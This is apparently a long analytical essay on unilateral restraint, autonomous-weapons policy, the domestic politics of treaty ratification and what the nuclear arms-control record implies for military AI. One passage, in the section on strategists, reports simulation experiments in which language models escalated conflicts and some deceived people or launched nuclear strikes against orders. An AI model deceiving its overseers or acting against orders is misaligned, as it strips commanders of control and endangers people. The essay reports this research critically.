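| Step | What others did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963: Kennedy says the United States will not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states do not | The Soviet Union printed his speech, stopped jamming the Voice of America and said it had halted production of strategic bombers | Eight weeks, until the two governments and Britain signed a treaty against such tests. Neither superpower has tested in the atmosphere since. |
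| November 1969: Nixon renounces biological weapons and orders the stocks destroyed | The Soviet Union agreed to a ban in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme | The United States is not known to have resumed |
| September 1991: George H. W. Bush withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons and promises to destroy many of them | Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992 | Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons. American officials later accused Russia of not finishing. |
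| April 2022: the United States pledges not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles | More than 30 states made the same pledge, but Russia, China and India did not | Nobody is known to have carried out such a test in the following three years |

Kennedy's test pause comes closest to Osgood's plan. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode the Kennedy experiment, traced a series of exchanges that ran into the autumn. But the pause may not have caused them. Both countries had finished large test series in late 1962, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev had already agreed to the test-ban talks that Kennedy announced in the same speech.

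Nixon renounced biological weapons unilaterally. His advisers considered them unreliable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. None of these reasons depended on how the Soviet Union responded, which helps explain why the policy lasted. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind only when he toured American sites in December 1991.

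Bush wanted to act quickly in 1991 because the attempted coup in Moscow that August had raised the question of who would control Soviet nuclear artillery shells and mines if the country broke up. Negotiating a treaty could be slow, and the one on long-range weapons that the two governments had just signed had taken nine years. Gorbachev was also worried about who would control his weapons. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives worked quickly because both governments wanted the weapons back under guard and neither would have gained much by cheating. The lack of inspections made later American complaints about Russia hard to settle.

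The anti-satellite pledge followed a Russian test in November 2021 that left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Only one of the four countries that had destroyed a satellite in such a test has made the pledge. Russia and China also voted against a UN resolution that called on all states to make it. Most of the governments that joined had no anti-satellite missile to test. Testing has paused, but these tests were never frequent, and a pause of a few years could easily have happened without the pledge.

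### Which steps get an answer

A state can respond to a rival's restraint only if it can observe the restraint. Seismometers, aircraft and satellites could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and radar can count satellite debris. Soviet officials could not see that American laboratories had given up biological weapons, even after Nixon had announced the decision and the United States had destroyed its stocks.

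The state must also be able to tolerate the rival not reciprocating. Kennedy could have resumed testing, and the United States can still hit satellites with interceptors built for missile defence. But the rival learns nothing from a step that requires no sacrifice, because a government that meant to cheat would take it too. Suppose the rival estimates a 0.3 chance that the state is a cooperator. If a cooperator and a cheat are equally likely to take some step, the estimate stays at 0.3. If a cooperator would take it nine times in ten and a cheat only half the time, the estimate rises to about 0.44. Four such steps raise it to about 0.82, which in the earlier example was enough to justify restraint even with S at −10.

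This is a good argument for Osgood's series of small concessions, but it assumes that each step is separate evidence. A patient cheat might take all the small steps to gain from breaking the large one.

Finally, the rival has to understand the step as an invitation. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda, pointed out that the Soviets had just completed a series of tests, and continued its own. Gorbachev gave up the moratorium after about eighteen months. The step was visible and generous by Osgood's standard, but the administration wanted to keep testing and would have refused however the invitation was worded.

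### When a rival exploits restraint

Critics of unilateral steps argue that an aggressive rival will use the time to get ahead. The best case for this view is the earlier pause in nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing it would, and set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. Such a large series takes long preparation, so the Soviets must have been getting ready while the talks continued. Kennedy said the following March that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

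The moratorium was already weak by then. Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States felt free to resume testing, and France, an American ally, had started testing in 1960. The Soviet advantage was also temporary. The United States conducted an underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet test, although it took until April 1962 to start a full series in the atmosphere. Kennedy's 1963 pause also had no inspectors, but it covered only tests that the United States could detect from a distance.

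The Soviet biological programme is the more worrying case because the Americans did not discover its scale for two decades. They could tolerate the cheating, however, because they had other ways to deter an attack.

A state can stop fielding a software-based weapon but continue to develop and test it, so that it is ready to install if a rival cheats. This makes restraint less risky but also less convincing, since a government preparing to cheat would do the same.

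### Directive 3000.09

National rules on autonomous weapons are the nearest thing to unilateral restraint on military AI. The best known is Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes its requirements. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins. It needs approval again before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Tests must show that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must examine it again. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of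 "urgent military need".

None of this forbids any weapon. American officials have said that the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do, which suggests reciprocal restraint. But they have not publicly confirmed whether it is already developing them, so a rival can't tell whether it is holding back.

The directive's future is uncertain. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for systems that commanders can control, but also for faster adoption of AI and a "decisive and enduring" advantage over every adversary. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He warned that adversaries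 might trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons to turn host countries against American bases (Gallego, 2026). The update was due in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

A rival can read the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons but can't see how the department applies it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop in 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Even Americans have misread US policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel, then in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons, who wrongly said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise every engagement. Allied rules are no easier to interpret. British policy asks for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian army website, and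 a rival would struggle to say what would violate that.

Preparations for autonomous warfare are much easier to see. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A Chinese planner would probably give more weight to the money and the command than to a review procedure.

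It is harder to establish whether the directive has stopped the United States from doing anything. In 2019, seven years after the first version, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense infers that either no proposed weapon met the criteria or some had received waivers. Developers may also have kept a human in the loop to avoid the review. The colonel's mistake may have made the policy stricter in practice than on paper. Showing real restraint would require an example of a weapon that the armed forces wanted and could have built, but changed or cancelled because of the directive. The public record includes no clear example.

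The directive's main purpose is to prevent accidents and unlawful attacks, which an army wants to avoid whatever its enemies do. That gives it some of the durability of Nixon's decision. But it was probably never meant to persuade a rival, and it does not invite other states to reciprocate. A government planning to use autonomous weapons on a large scale would also want them to work properly, so the directive by itself should hardly change a rival's estimate of American intentions.

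Congress may make the rule more binding. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June 2026 would write the review process into law, require records of how weapons select targets, and set up a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A statute would be harder for a president to drop than a directive, but most of the new records would stay inside the government.

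The Pentagon must already send Congress an annual report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and tell Congress about waivers. Making the totals public and inviting China to do the same would be an easy step of the kind Osgood proposed. Neither side could check the other's totals, but if the Pentagon named a weapon it had refused to field, outsiders could at least watch for that weapon to appear.

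## Armed services, bureaucracies and domestic politics

An arms limit can serve a state's interests and still fail at home, because the people who must approve it or carry it out may lose from it. Armed services protect the weapons they have built their plans around. Legislatures can refuse to ratify a treaty. A leader whom voters consider soft may be unable to win support for a deal that a hardliner could easily sign.

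### Which weapons a service wants to use

When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, the bombing of cities, and the use of gas. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, asks why accidents helped to end restraint in submarine warfare and bombing but not in the use of gas. He attributes the difference to organisational culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service prepares to use a forbidden weapon that fits those beliefs and treats an enemy's lapse as a reason to use it too, but it tends to overlook lapses involving a weapon that doesn't fit.

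On 3 September 1939 a German submarine sank the passenger liner Athenia and killed 112 people, although Hitler had ordered his navy to follow the rules of submarine warfare. The evening was clear and the submarine was close, and Legro blames the crew's training. German crews had learned to attack trade and never miss a chance, and they received instructions on the rules only on the eve of war. The British navy, by contrast, expected its submarines to scout and occasionally attack warships. That December the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen at about 2,000 yards. The Bremen was serving as a troopship, so the Salmon could lawfully have torpedoed it. Instead it surfaced and ordered the ship to stop, as the rules required for merchant ships, but a German aircraft chased it off.

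The German and British air forces differed in a similar way. The German air force existed mainly to support the army, and it hardly reacted when British bombers struck German towns in May 1940. British air officers had believed since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's morale. When stray German bombs fell on London in August, Britain responded by sending about 100 bombers to Berlin.

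Neither the German nor the British army liked gas. It slowed the fast advances that German generals planned, and British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it. When Polish troops used mustard gas at a bridge in 1939 and killed several Germans, the German command assumed that nobody senior had ordered the attack and stopped the Foreign Ministry from publicising it. When German bombs hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari in 1943, the Allies at first tried to keep the release of the gas secret.

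Legro tests four theories against seven outcomes. The theory based on culture matches all seven. The usual theory of military organisations, which predicts that every service will push for escalation, matches three. The security dilemma and the theory that accidents in war are random match two each.

This score somewhat overstates the theory's success. One of the seven outcomes is a British submarine sinking another British submarine by mistake, which broke no limit. Legro also infers beliefs partly from plans and equipment, which determined what each side was able to do. And Britain was losing in May 1940 while Germany was winning, so Germany had less reason to escalate. His best reply is that German restraint over bombing cities continued after France fell and Britain refused to make peace. On gas, he points out that British chiefs still wouldn't accept evidence of Japanese use in 1944,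 when India was no longer at risk of a gas attack. Fear of reprisal explains that poorly, but it does explain why Japan used gas only against an enemy that had none. Culture therefore probably reinforced the fear of reprisal rather than replacing it.

### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1963

A service that dislikes a treaty can also bargain over it. Senators were unlikely to approve the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, opposed it. The Chiefs supported it on four conditions, known as safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better means of detecting other countries' tests. President Kennedy gave these assurances to Senate leaders in writing, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes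 to 19.

The United States conducted about twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it, and all the later tests were underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow warhead development, which was what the services cared about.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes the same pattern in later treaties. Shortly before SALT I in 1972, the defense secretary and the Chiefs demanded new weapons, and the Nixon administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway. A Pentagon official wrote that the Chiefs' support for SALT II came out of a "silent bargaining process".

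### Why doves pay more

The Chiefs' support may not be enough for a president whom senators distrust. Kreps and colleagues explain the distrust with a model in which a politician values military spending according to

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to its armed forces, r is the rival's share, and g measures how hawkish the politician is. The first term is what remains for civilian use, and the second is how much the politician values the country's share of whatever the two states compete over.

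Suppose both states spend 0.16, and a treaty would cut both to 0.12:

| | No treaty | Both cut | Only this state cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.36) | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Moderate (g = 0.64) | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Hawk (g = 1) | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.31 |

Hawks, moderates and doves all prefer a treaty that the rival obeys to no treaty. Doves would also prefer a treaty that the rival breaks, because they want to cut spending in any case. A senator who can't judge the rival can therefore treat a signature as evidence that the rival will obey only if the signer is a hawk or a moderate.

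A dovish president can get around this by winning over a respected expert in the Senate. One senator said that SALT "hurts your head", so colleagues looked for somebody they could trust. The expert can demand concessions in return for an endorsement, usually more military spending on things the treaty doesn't cover. In the model, the endorsement is informative even though everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because the expert would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty. Real senators would struggle to judge a treaty's safety so precisely from the size of the concessions.

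Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties on long-range nuclear weapons:

| Treaty | President | Main concessions at home | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon, Republican | A submarine and a bomber he mostly wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | Defence budget growth of about 4 percent instead of 3 | None |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | George W. Bush, Republican | Almost none | 95–0 |
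| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71–26 |

Carter came close to getting SALT II ratified. Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, was leaning towards supporting it in return for a larger defence budget when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter then withdrew the treaty from the Senate. To win support for New START, Obama first courted Senator Jon Kyl, who accepted promises of funding but then refused to back the treaty, so the administration turned to Senator Bob Corker and to former Republican officials.

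Two pairs are a small sample, and the circumstances differed within each. SALT II limited more than SALT I had, and Russia had invaded Georgia before New START. Some of the opposition was also partisan, which is indistinguishable from hawkishness in this model. Still, of 15 major treaties and agreements that both the United States and Moscow have signed since 1945, the Senate voted down only one, the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests, and a president withdrew only one from Senate consideration, both of them signed by Democrats.

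Ordinary voters react much as senators do. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks ran a survey experiment in which a fictional American president either made a peaceful gesture towards China or kept to existing policy. Good Authority reports that the gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if respondents had read that the president was a dove, and by 12 if he was a hawk. Both kinds of president lost support by making the gesture, so even a hawk needs a reason to make one. Arms control treaties may get less public attention than the gesture did in the experiment. Just before the vote on New START, 83 percent of Americans told pollsters they had heard little or nothing about it.

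Among leaders who don't face elections, doves may be better placed than hawks to reach agreements. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that an autocrat doesn't need to persuade voters, so an autocratic dove can act on a preference for compromise. The best pairing would then be a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Goldfien's two main cases both have this pairing and ended in better relations, so they can't show how often other pairings fail. Other pairings can succeed, since Mao, whom few would call a dove, improved relations with Nixon.

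### Political upheaval as an opening

Domestic politics can block a deal, but Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which draws on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, that political turmoil often helps rivals reach one. A change of leader or a domestic crisis makes rivals less sure that a state will behave as it did before. Governments that had trusted an informal understanding then want a written agreement, which Vaynman calls hedging. Governments that had expected cheating see some chance that a deal would work, and may risk one if it includes strong inspections.

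A simple example shows both effects. Suppose having no deal is worth 0, a deal is worth 3 if the rival complies, and an informal deal is worth −6 if the rival cheats. Written reports subtract 0.3 from a deal's value and halve the damage from cheating. Inspections subtract 1, mostly because they expose secrets, and prevent the damage entirely.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal deal | Deal with reports | Deal with inspections | Best choice |
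|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.85 | Informal deal |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.40 | Reports |
| 0.50 | −1.50 | −0.30 | 0.50 | Inspections |
| 0.90 | −5.10 | −2.70 | −0.70 | No deal |

Upheaval moves a government's estimate towards the middle of the table from either end. But for a government that starts at 0.90, the benefit comes from becoming more hopeful, and a deal would be easier still if the estimate fell to 0.05.

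Vaynman's opening case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At a meeting with Reagan on 10 September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and therefore how much inspection the treaty needed. In Moscow, a December 1986 memorandum had described Reagan as in a "serious position" after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. The two governments then signed a treaty with very intrusive inspections, as Vaynman's theory predicts.

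The American evidence is good, because the advisers were visibly unsure and wanted inspections for that reason. The Soviet evidence is weaker. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether American policy was changing, but they could equally have thought that a weakened president needed a success and would concede more. The earlier round of talks also fits the theory poorly. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, after 18 years in power, and the talks collapsed a year later. His successor, Yuri Andropov, had run the KGB and perhaps gave the Americans little reason to expect a change. But if only some changes of leader count, the theory needs a way to identify them that doesn't depend on whether a treaty followed.

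The case also can't separate the effects of uncertainty from those of good news, since Gorbachev's arrival brought both. It is better evidence for a weaker claim, that governments needn't wait for warm relations before pursuing arms control. Egel and Vaynman (2021) make that claim in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. They also warn that domestic politicians may demand more transparency than a deal needs, and that the extra inspections can then cause the deal to fail.

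Vaynman's second path does not lead to a deal on military AI if inspections can't show whether software chose a target. In that case, a government that moves from 0.90 to 0.50 in the table still prefers no deal.

### The interests behind military AI in Washington

The American armed services were built around crewed aircraft, ships and tanks, and fighter pilots may be ambivalent about software that does their job. By Legro's argument, this ambivalence could make the services more willing to accept some limits on autonomy. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is likely to change this, because its officers' budgets and promotions will depend on the weapons a treaty would restrict.

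Companies are a newer source of pressure. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups get involved in arms control, and most that do are ideological. In trade policy, by contrast, many groups have money at stake, so a president has to make concessions to more of them and has a smaller information advantage. Military AI could come to resemble trade. Anduril and Shield AI, two young American firms, sell aircraft that fly themselves, and a ban on some kinds of autonomy could cost them sales. But companies' interests differ. Palantir sells software that helps officers choose targets, and a rule requiring an officer to approve each target might help it.

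If a president did bring the Senate a treaty against drones that hunt people, he or she would probably have to offer more money for autonomous weapons the treaty didn't cover to win approval. In November 2026, Bessent described an understanding in which Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. It needed no Senate vote, so it required no such concession, but a later president can drop it just as easily.

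Suppliers can also try to impose limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed many military uses but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Defense Department insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in the two excluded uses, but that a company should not dictate what the military may do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

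The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

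The department fought hard against a limit on something it said it did not plan to do, much as the United States voted against a UN text on nuclear command that matched its own promise. This suggests that the department objects to losing the choice, regardless of its plans. The dispute is weaker evidence about arms control between states, because Anthropic's terms bound only the American side. The department might accept the same limit if China did too.

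### What is known about China

The Chinese armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Since at least 2019, official doctrine has held that war is becoming "intelligentised", meaning that AI will be used in every part of it, so Chinese officers also have plans and careers that depend on the technology. China's legislature is not known to have rejected an arms control treaty that the leadership wanted. It has never ratified the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, but observers usually say this is because the leadership is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

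Outsiders know much less about whether Chinese services or arms firms resist particular limits, or what they would want in exchange. Historians can describe the Soviet General Staff's objections to inspection in 1986 because records of the Politburo meeting became available. No comparable Chinese record on military AI is public. According to Egel and Vaynman, the Soviets also worried that openness to Western audiences would lead Soviet citizens to doubt the system's authority, and a similar worry might apply in China.

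Xi has also removed several of his most senior generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking officer. This upheaval might be the kind of opening Vaynman describes. But foreign governments can't tell whether the purge removed opponents of restraint or officers who would have warned Xi about unreliable weapons.

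## What the nuclear record does and does not show

Washington and Moscow kept some limit on their largest weapons for most of the half-century after 1972, despite mutual suspicion and obstruction from armed services and senators. People who hope to limit military AI often start from this record. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that replacing "nuclear weapons" with "AI" in a history of the Cold War would give a similar story. They chose the comparison because the dangers seem equally grave, no other case offers so long a record of hostile superpowers reaching verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. That familiarity makes the comparison easy to explain but doesn't show that it is valid. The nuclear record is a guide only if military AI shares the features that made nuclear limits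 possible.

*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) draws three lessons from nuclear weapons: norms can slow their spread, groups of experts can bring about arms control, and complex military systems will keep having accidents whatever governments promise about human control.

### Norms and the spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. That fits Maas's claim about norms, but countries that wanted a bomb also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and several that could have done so, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection instead.

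McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that the stigma on nuclear weapons was only one of several safeguards. He thinks a similar stigma would come under more pressure with AI, because many AI systems are easy to copy once somebody has paid to invent them. Governments would also have to agree on which uses to condemn, since AI is spread throughout society. He suggests starting with narrow military uses such as targeted killing, though he thought even this was unlikely in 2024.

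The nuclear case cannot show what a norm achieves without physical obstacles to building the weapon. Landmines are a better test because they are easy to make, and five states left the treaty banning them when they felt threatened.

### The strategists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best evidence for Maas's claim about experts is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, because it depends on the counterintuitive idea that a country may be safer if it leaves its cities undefended. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The surviving 100 could still ruin the attacker, so neither side attacks. If one side can shoot down 95 missiles, its defence hardly helps against a first strike of 1,000, but it stops all but five of the 100 fired in retaliation. The defence therefore mostly helps a state that strikes first, and a rival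 that sees this will build more missiles or plan to fire early. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors at each defended site, and a 1974 protocol cut the number of sites from two to one.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) attributes this reasoning to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence, values and a policy goal. Nobody had experienced a war between nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations of one came from theories and models, which gave the people who built them unusual influence. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, worked on a government study of how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defence would work as long as the Soviets tried to match it. In Adler's account, the American government adopted such ideas as its basis for negotiation, and they then spread to the Soviet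 Union.

The Soviets did need persuading to limit missile defences. In 1967 their premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to do so, arguing that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Adler attributes this to the Soviets having learned the strategists' theory. But the United States had also started building a missile defence, which survived in the Senate by one vote in 1969, and Soviet leaders may simply have wanted to stop it. Some of the treaty's American supporters did not need the theory to back it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes them as seeking a technological lead.

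The strategists' influence also faded quickly. By 1985, the historian Cameron recounts, Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The experts probably gave a common plan to governments that already had reasons to negotiate, which is a smaller achievement than persuading them to want limits.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to play a similar part by defining the dangers and developing tools to detect them. They describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models made decisions for fictional countries. All five escalated the conflict, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later experiment with 12 models, some deceived people or launched nuclear strikes against orders. These simulations used models that are now out of date, so they are weak evidence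 about any real command system. But American and Chinese researchers could both rerun such experiments, giving them common evidence to argue from.

McNamara worries that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists were. But the nuclear strategists had conflicts of interest too, since many worked at RAND, a research organisation that the US Air Force funded. Adler describes several factions among them, which agreed on enough to oppose people who thought a nuclear war could be won. Similarly, AI researchers probably don't need a consensus on superintelligence to agree that some military uses are unsafe.

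### Accidents under human control

Maas's third lesson comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster when the parts of a system affect each other in unexpected ways and there is little time to intervene. Extra safety measures can add new ways to fail. In November 1979, screens at American warning centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, broke procedure and reported the warning as a false alarm.

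Maas considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate for many military uses of AI, although Petrov's decision can be read as proof that a human in charge prevents disaster. An officer hurrying through a queue of suggested targets has less time for doubt than Petrov had. There have been too few serious false alarms to tell from the nuclear record whether good design or good luck prevented disaster.

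Accidents also endanger agreements, because a government can honour a limit and still cause an incident that looks like a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this risk before they capped any missiles, setting up a hotline in 1963 and promising in 1971 to tell each other immediately about an accidental nuclear detonation. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is a close equivalent. It may reassure them less because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, a government may be unable to explain why its software failed or guarantee that it won't fail again.

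### Are chips like uranium?

Nuclear treaties often counted something other than warheads. SALT I capped launchers, and New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Negotiators chose things that were hard to hide and roughly tracked the danger. This is the usual reply to the objection that inspectors can count warheads but cannot realistically count copies of a program.

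Advanced chips are the leading candidate for an AI equivalent of enriched uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues that governments should treat them that way, tracking them and denying them to dangerous buyers, because computing power is the main determinant of what an AI system can do and because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects. Chips also have one advantage over uranium, which is that the supply chain for the best chips is highly concentrated, while uranium and the plants that process it are relatively scattered (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

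*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty on this basis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that don't comply with safeguards. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could likewise buy large quantities of the best chips only if they agreed to security rules and passed compliance checks.

The comparison between chips and nuclear material fails in several respects. Sastry and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are harder to detect in transit because they give off no radiation. They also note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and is not the material being processed. A trained model can be moved off the chips that trained it, whereas a bomb has to contain its uranium.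 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that anyone with access to the model's weights can copy them without any comparable physical limit.

Physics also keeps the amount of material in a bomb within fairly narrow bounds, and nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one. By contrast, the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If better methods halved it every year, a cap set today would in five years permit abilities that now take 32 times the capped amount.

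Chip controls might still slow the development of a rival's largest models, but they would do little about drones that recognise people, which can run a small model on a cheap processor. Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing power only for military systems. They hypothesise that computing power corresponds more closely to danger in those systems than in AI generally, but they haven't tested this, and small drones are an obvious counterexample.

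### Private developers and uncertain dangers

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead the development of AI. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew this contrast in a 2023 article, and Fujimoto and Benz infer from it that companies may undervalue the national interest. McNamara adds that the American government will find it hard to restrain firms that give it a military advantage.

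This difference matters less for weapons than for AI in general, because armed forces decide what they buy and field. A government that has promised to keep operators in charge of its drones can keep that promise whatever its companies can build. Private development matters more for controlling who else gets the technology.

Kissinger and Allison also warn that AI moves faster than negotiations. Nuclear technology sometimes did too. While negotiators were working on SALT I, the United States began to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union followed. Both sides then added thousands of warheads while observing SALT I's cap on launchers.

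Mutual vulnerability is the feature of the nuclear case that military AI most clearly lacks. By the late 1960s each superpower knew that the other could destroy it even after suffering a surprise attack. Baker notes that states negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of the danger, while some of the risks from AI are still speculative. A government that expects AI to bring victory has little reason to give it up.

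People also disagreed about nuclear weapons at first. William Borden's *There Will Be No Time* (1946) predicted that nuclear powers would spare each other's cities and attack military targets, and that such wars could be won. Experts helped discredit this view, but they could point to Hiroshima and the weapons tests. There has been no comparable demonstration of military AI yet.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a substitute called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. For this to work, rivals would have to notice the project in time and be able to stop it without starting a war. The threat might work against a giant data centre, but it would hardly work against software that an army has already installed on thousands of drones.

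### Crises, parity and political relations

The first agreement to cap the superpowers' missiles came 27 years after the first atomic bomb. Three conditions might explain when nuclear agreements became possible:

| Agreement | Serious crisis shortly before | Rough nuclear parity | Political relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban (1963) | Cuba, 1962 | No, the United States was far ahead | Recovering |
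| SALT I and the ABM Treaty (1972) | None as grave as Cuba | Yes | Improving, despite the war in Vietnam |
| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | War scare of 1983 | Yes, overall | Improving quickly |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | None | Yes | Good |
| New START (2010) | Russia's war with Georgia, 2008 | Yes | Briefly better |

Crises explain the agreements least well. The Cuban missile crisis probably hastened the test ban, but the superpowers didn't cap their missiles until nine years after the ban. Parity explains them better, since every agreement in the table that limited numbers came after the two arsenals had become roughly equal. The test ban came before parity, but it didn't limit how many weapons each side could have, and rules about how armies use AI wouldn't either.

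McNamara suggests that the European Union could start with small steps of the kind Osgood recommended, because it trails in AI and cares less about military advantage. But the United States and China see each other as their main competitor, so neither would learn much about the other from European restraint.

Good relations help. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes how quickly the two governments negotiated the Moscow Treaty while goodwill lasted. But the treaty had no inspections of its own, and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day it expired. Nixon signed the much more detailed agreements of 1972 in Moscow at a worse moment, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships used. Hostile governments can therefore agree to serious limits, though five agreements between the same two powers are too few to show which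 causes mattered.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that this left the two largest arsenals without any cap for the first time in more than half a century. The arsenals were still roughly equal, so parity alone was not enough to preserve the limits. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow offered to keep the caps after the expiry, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

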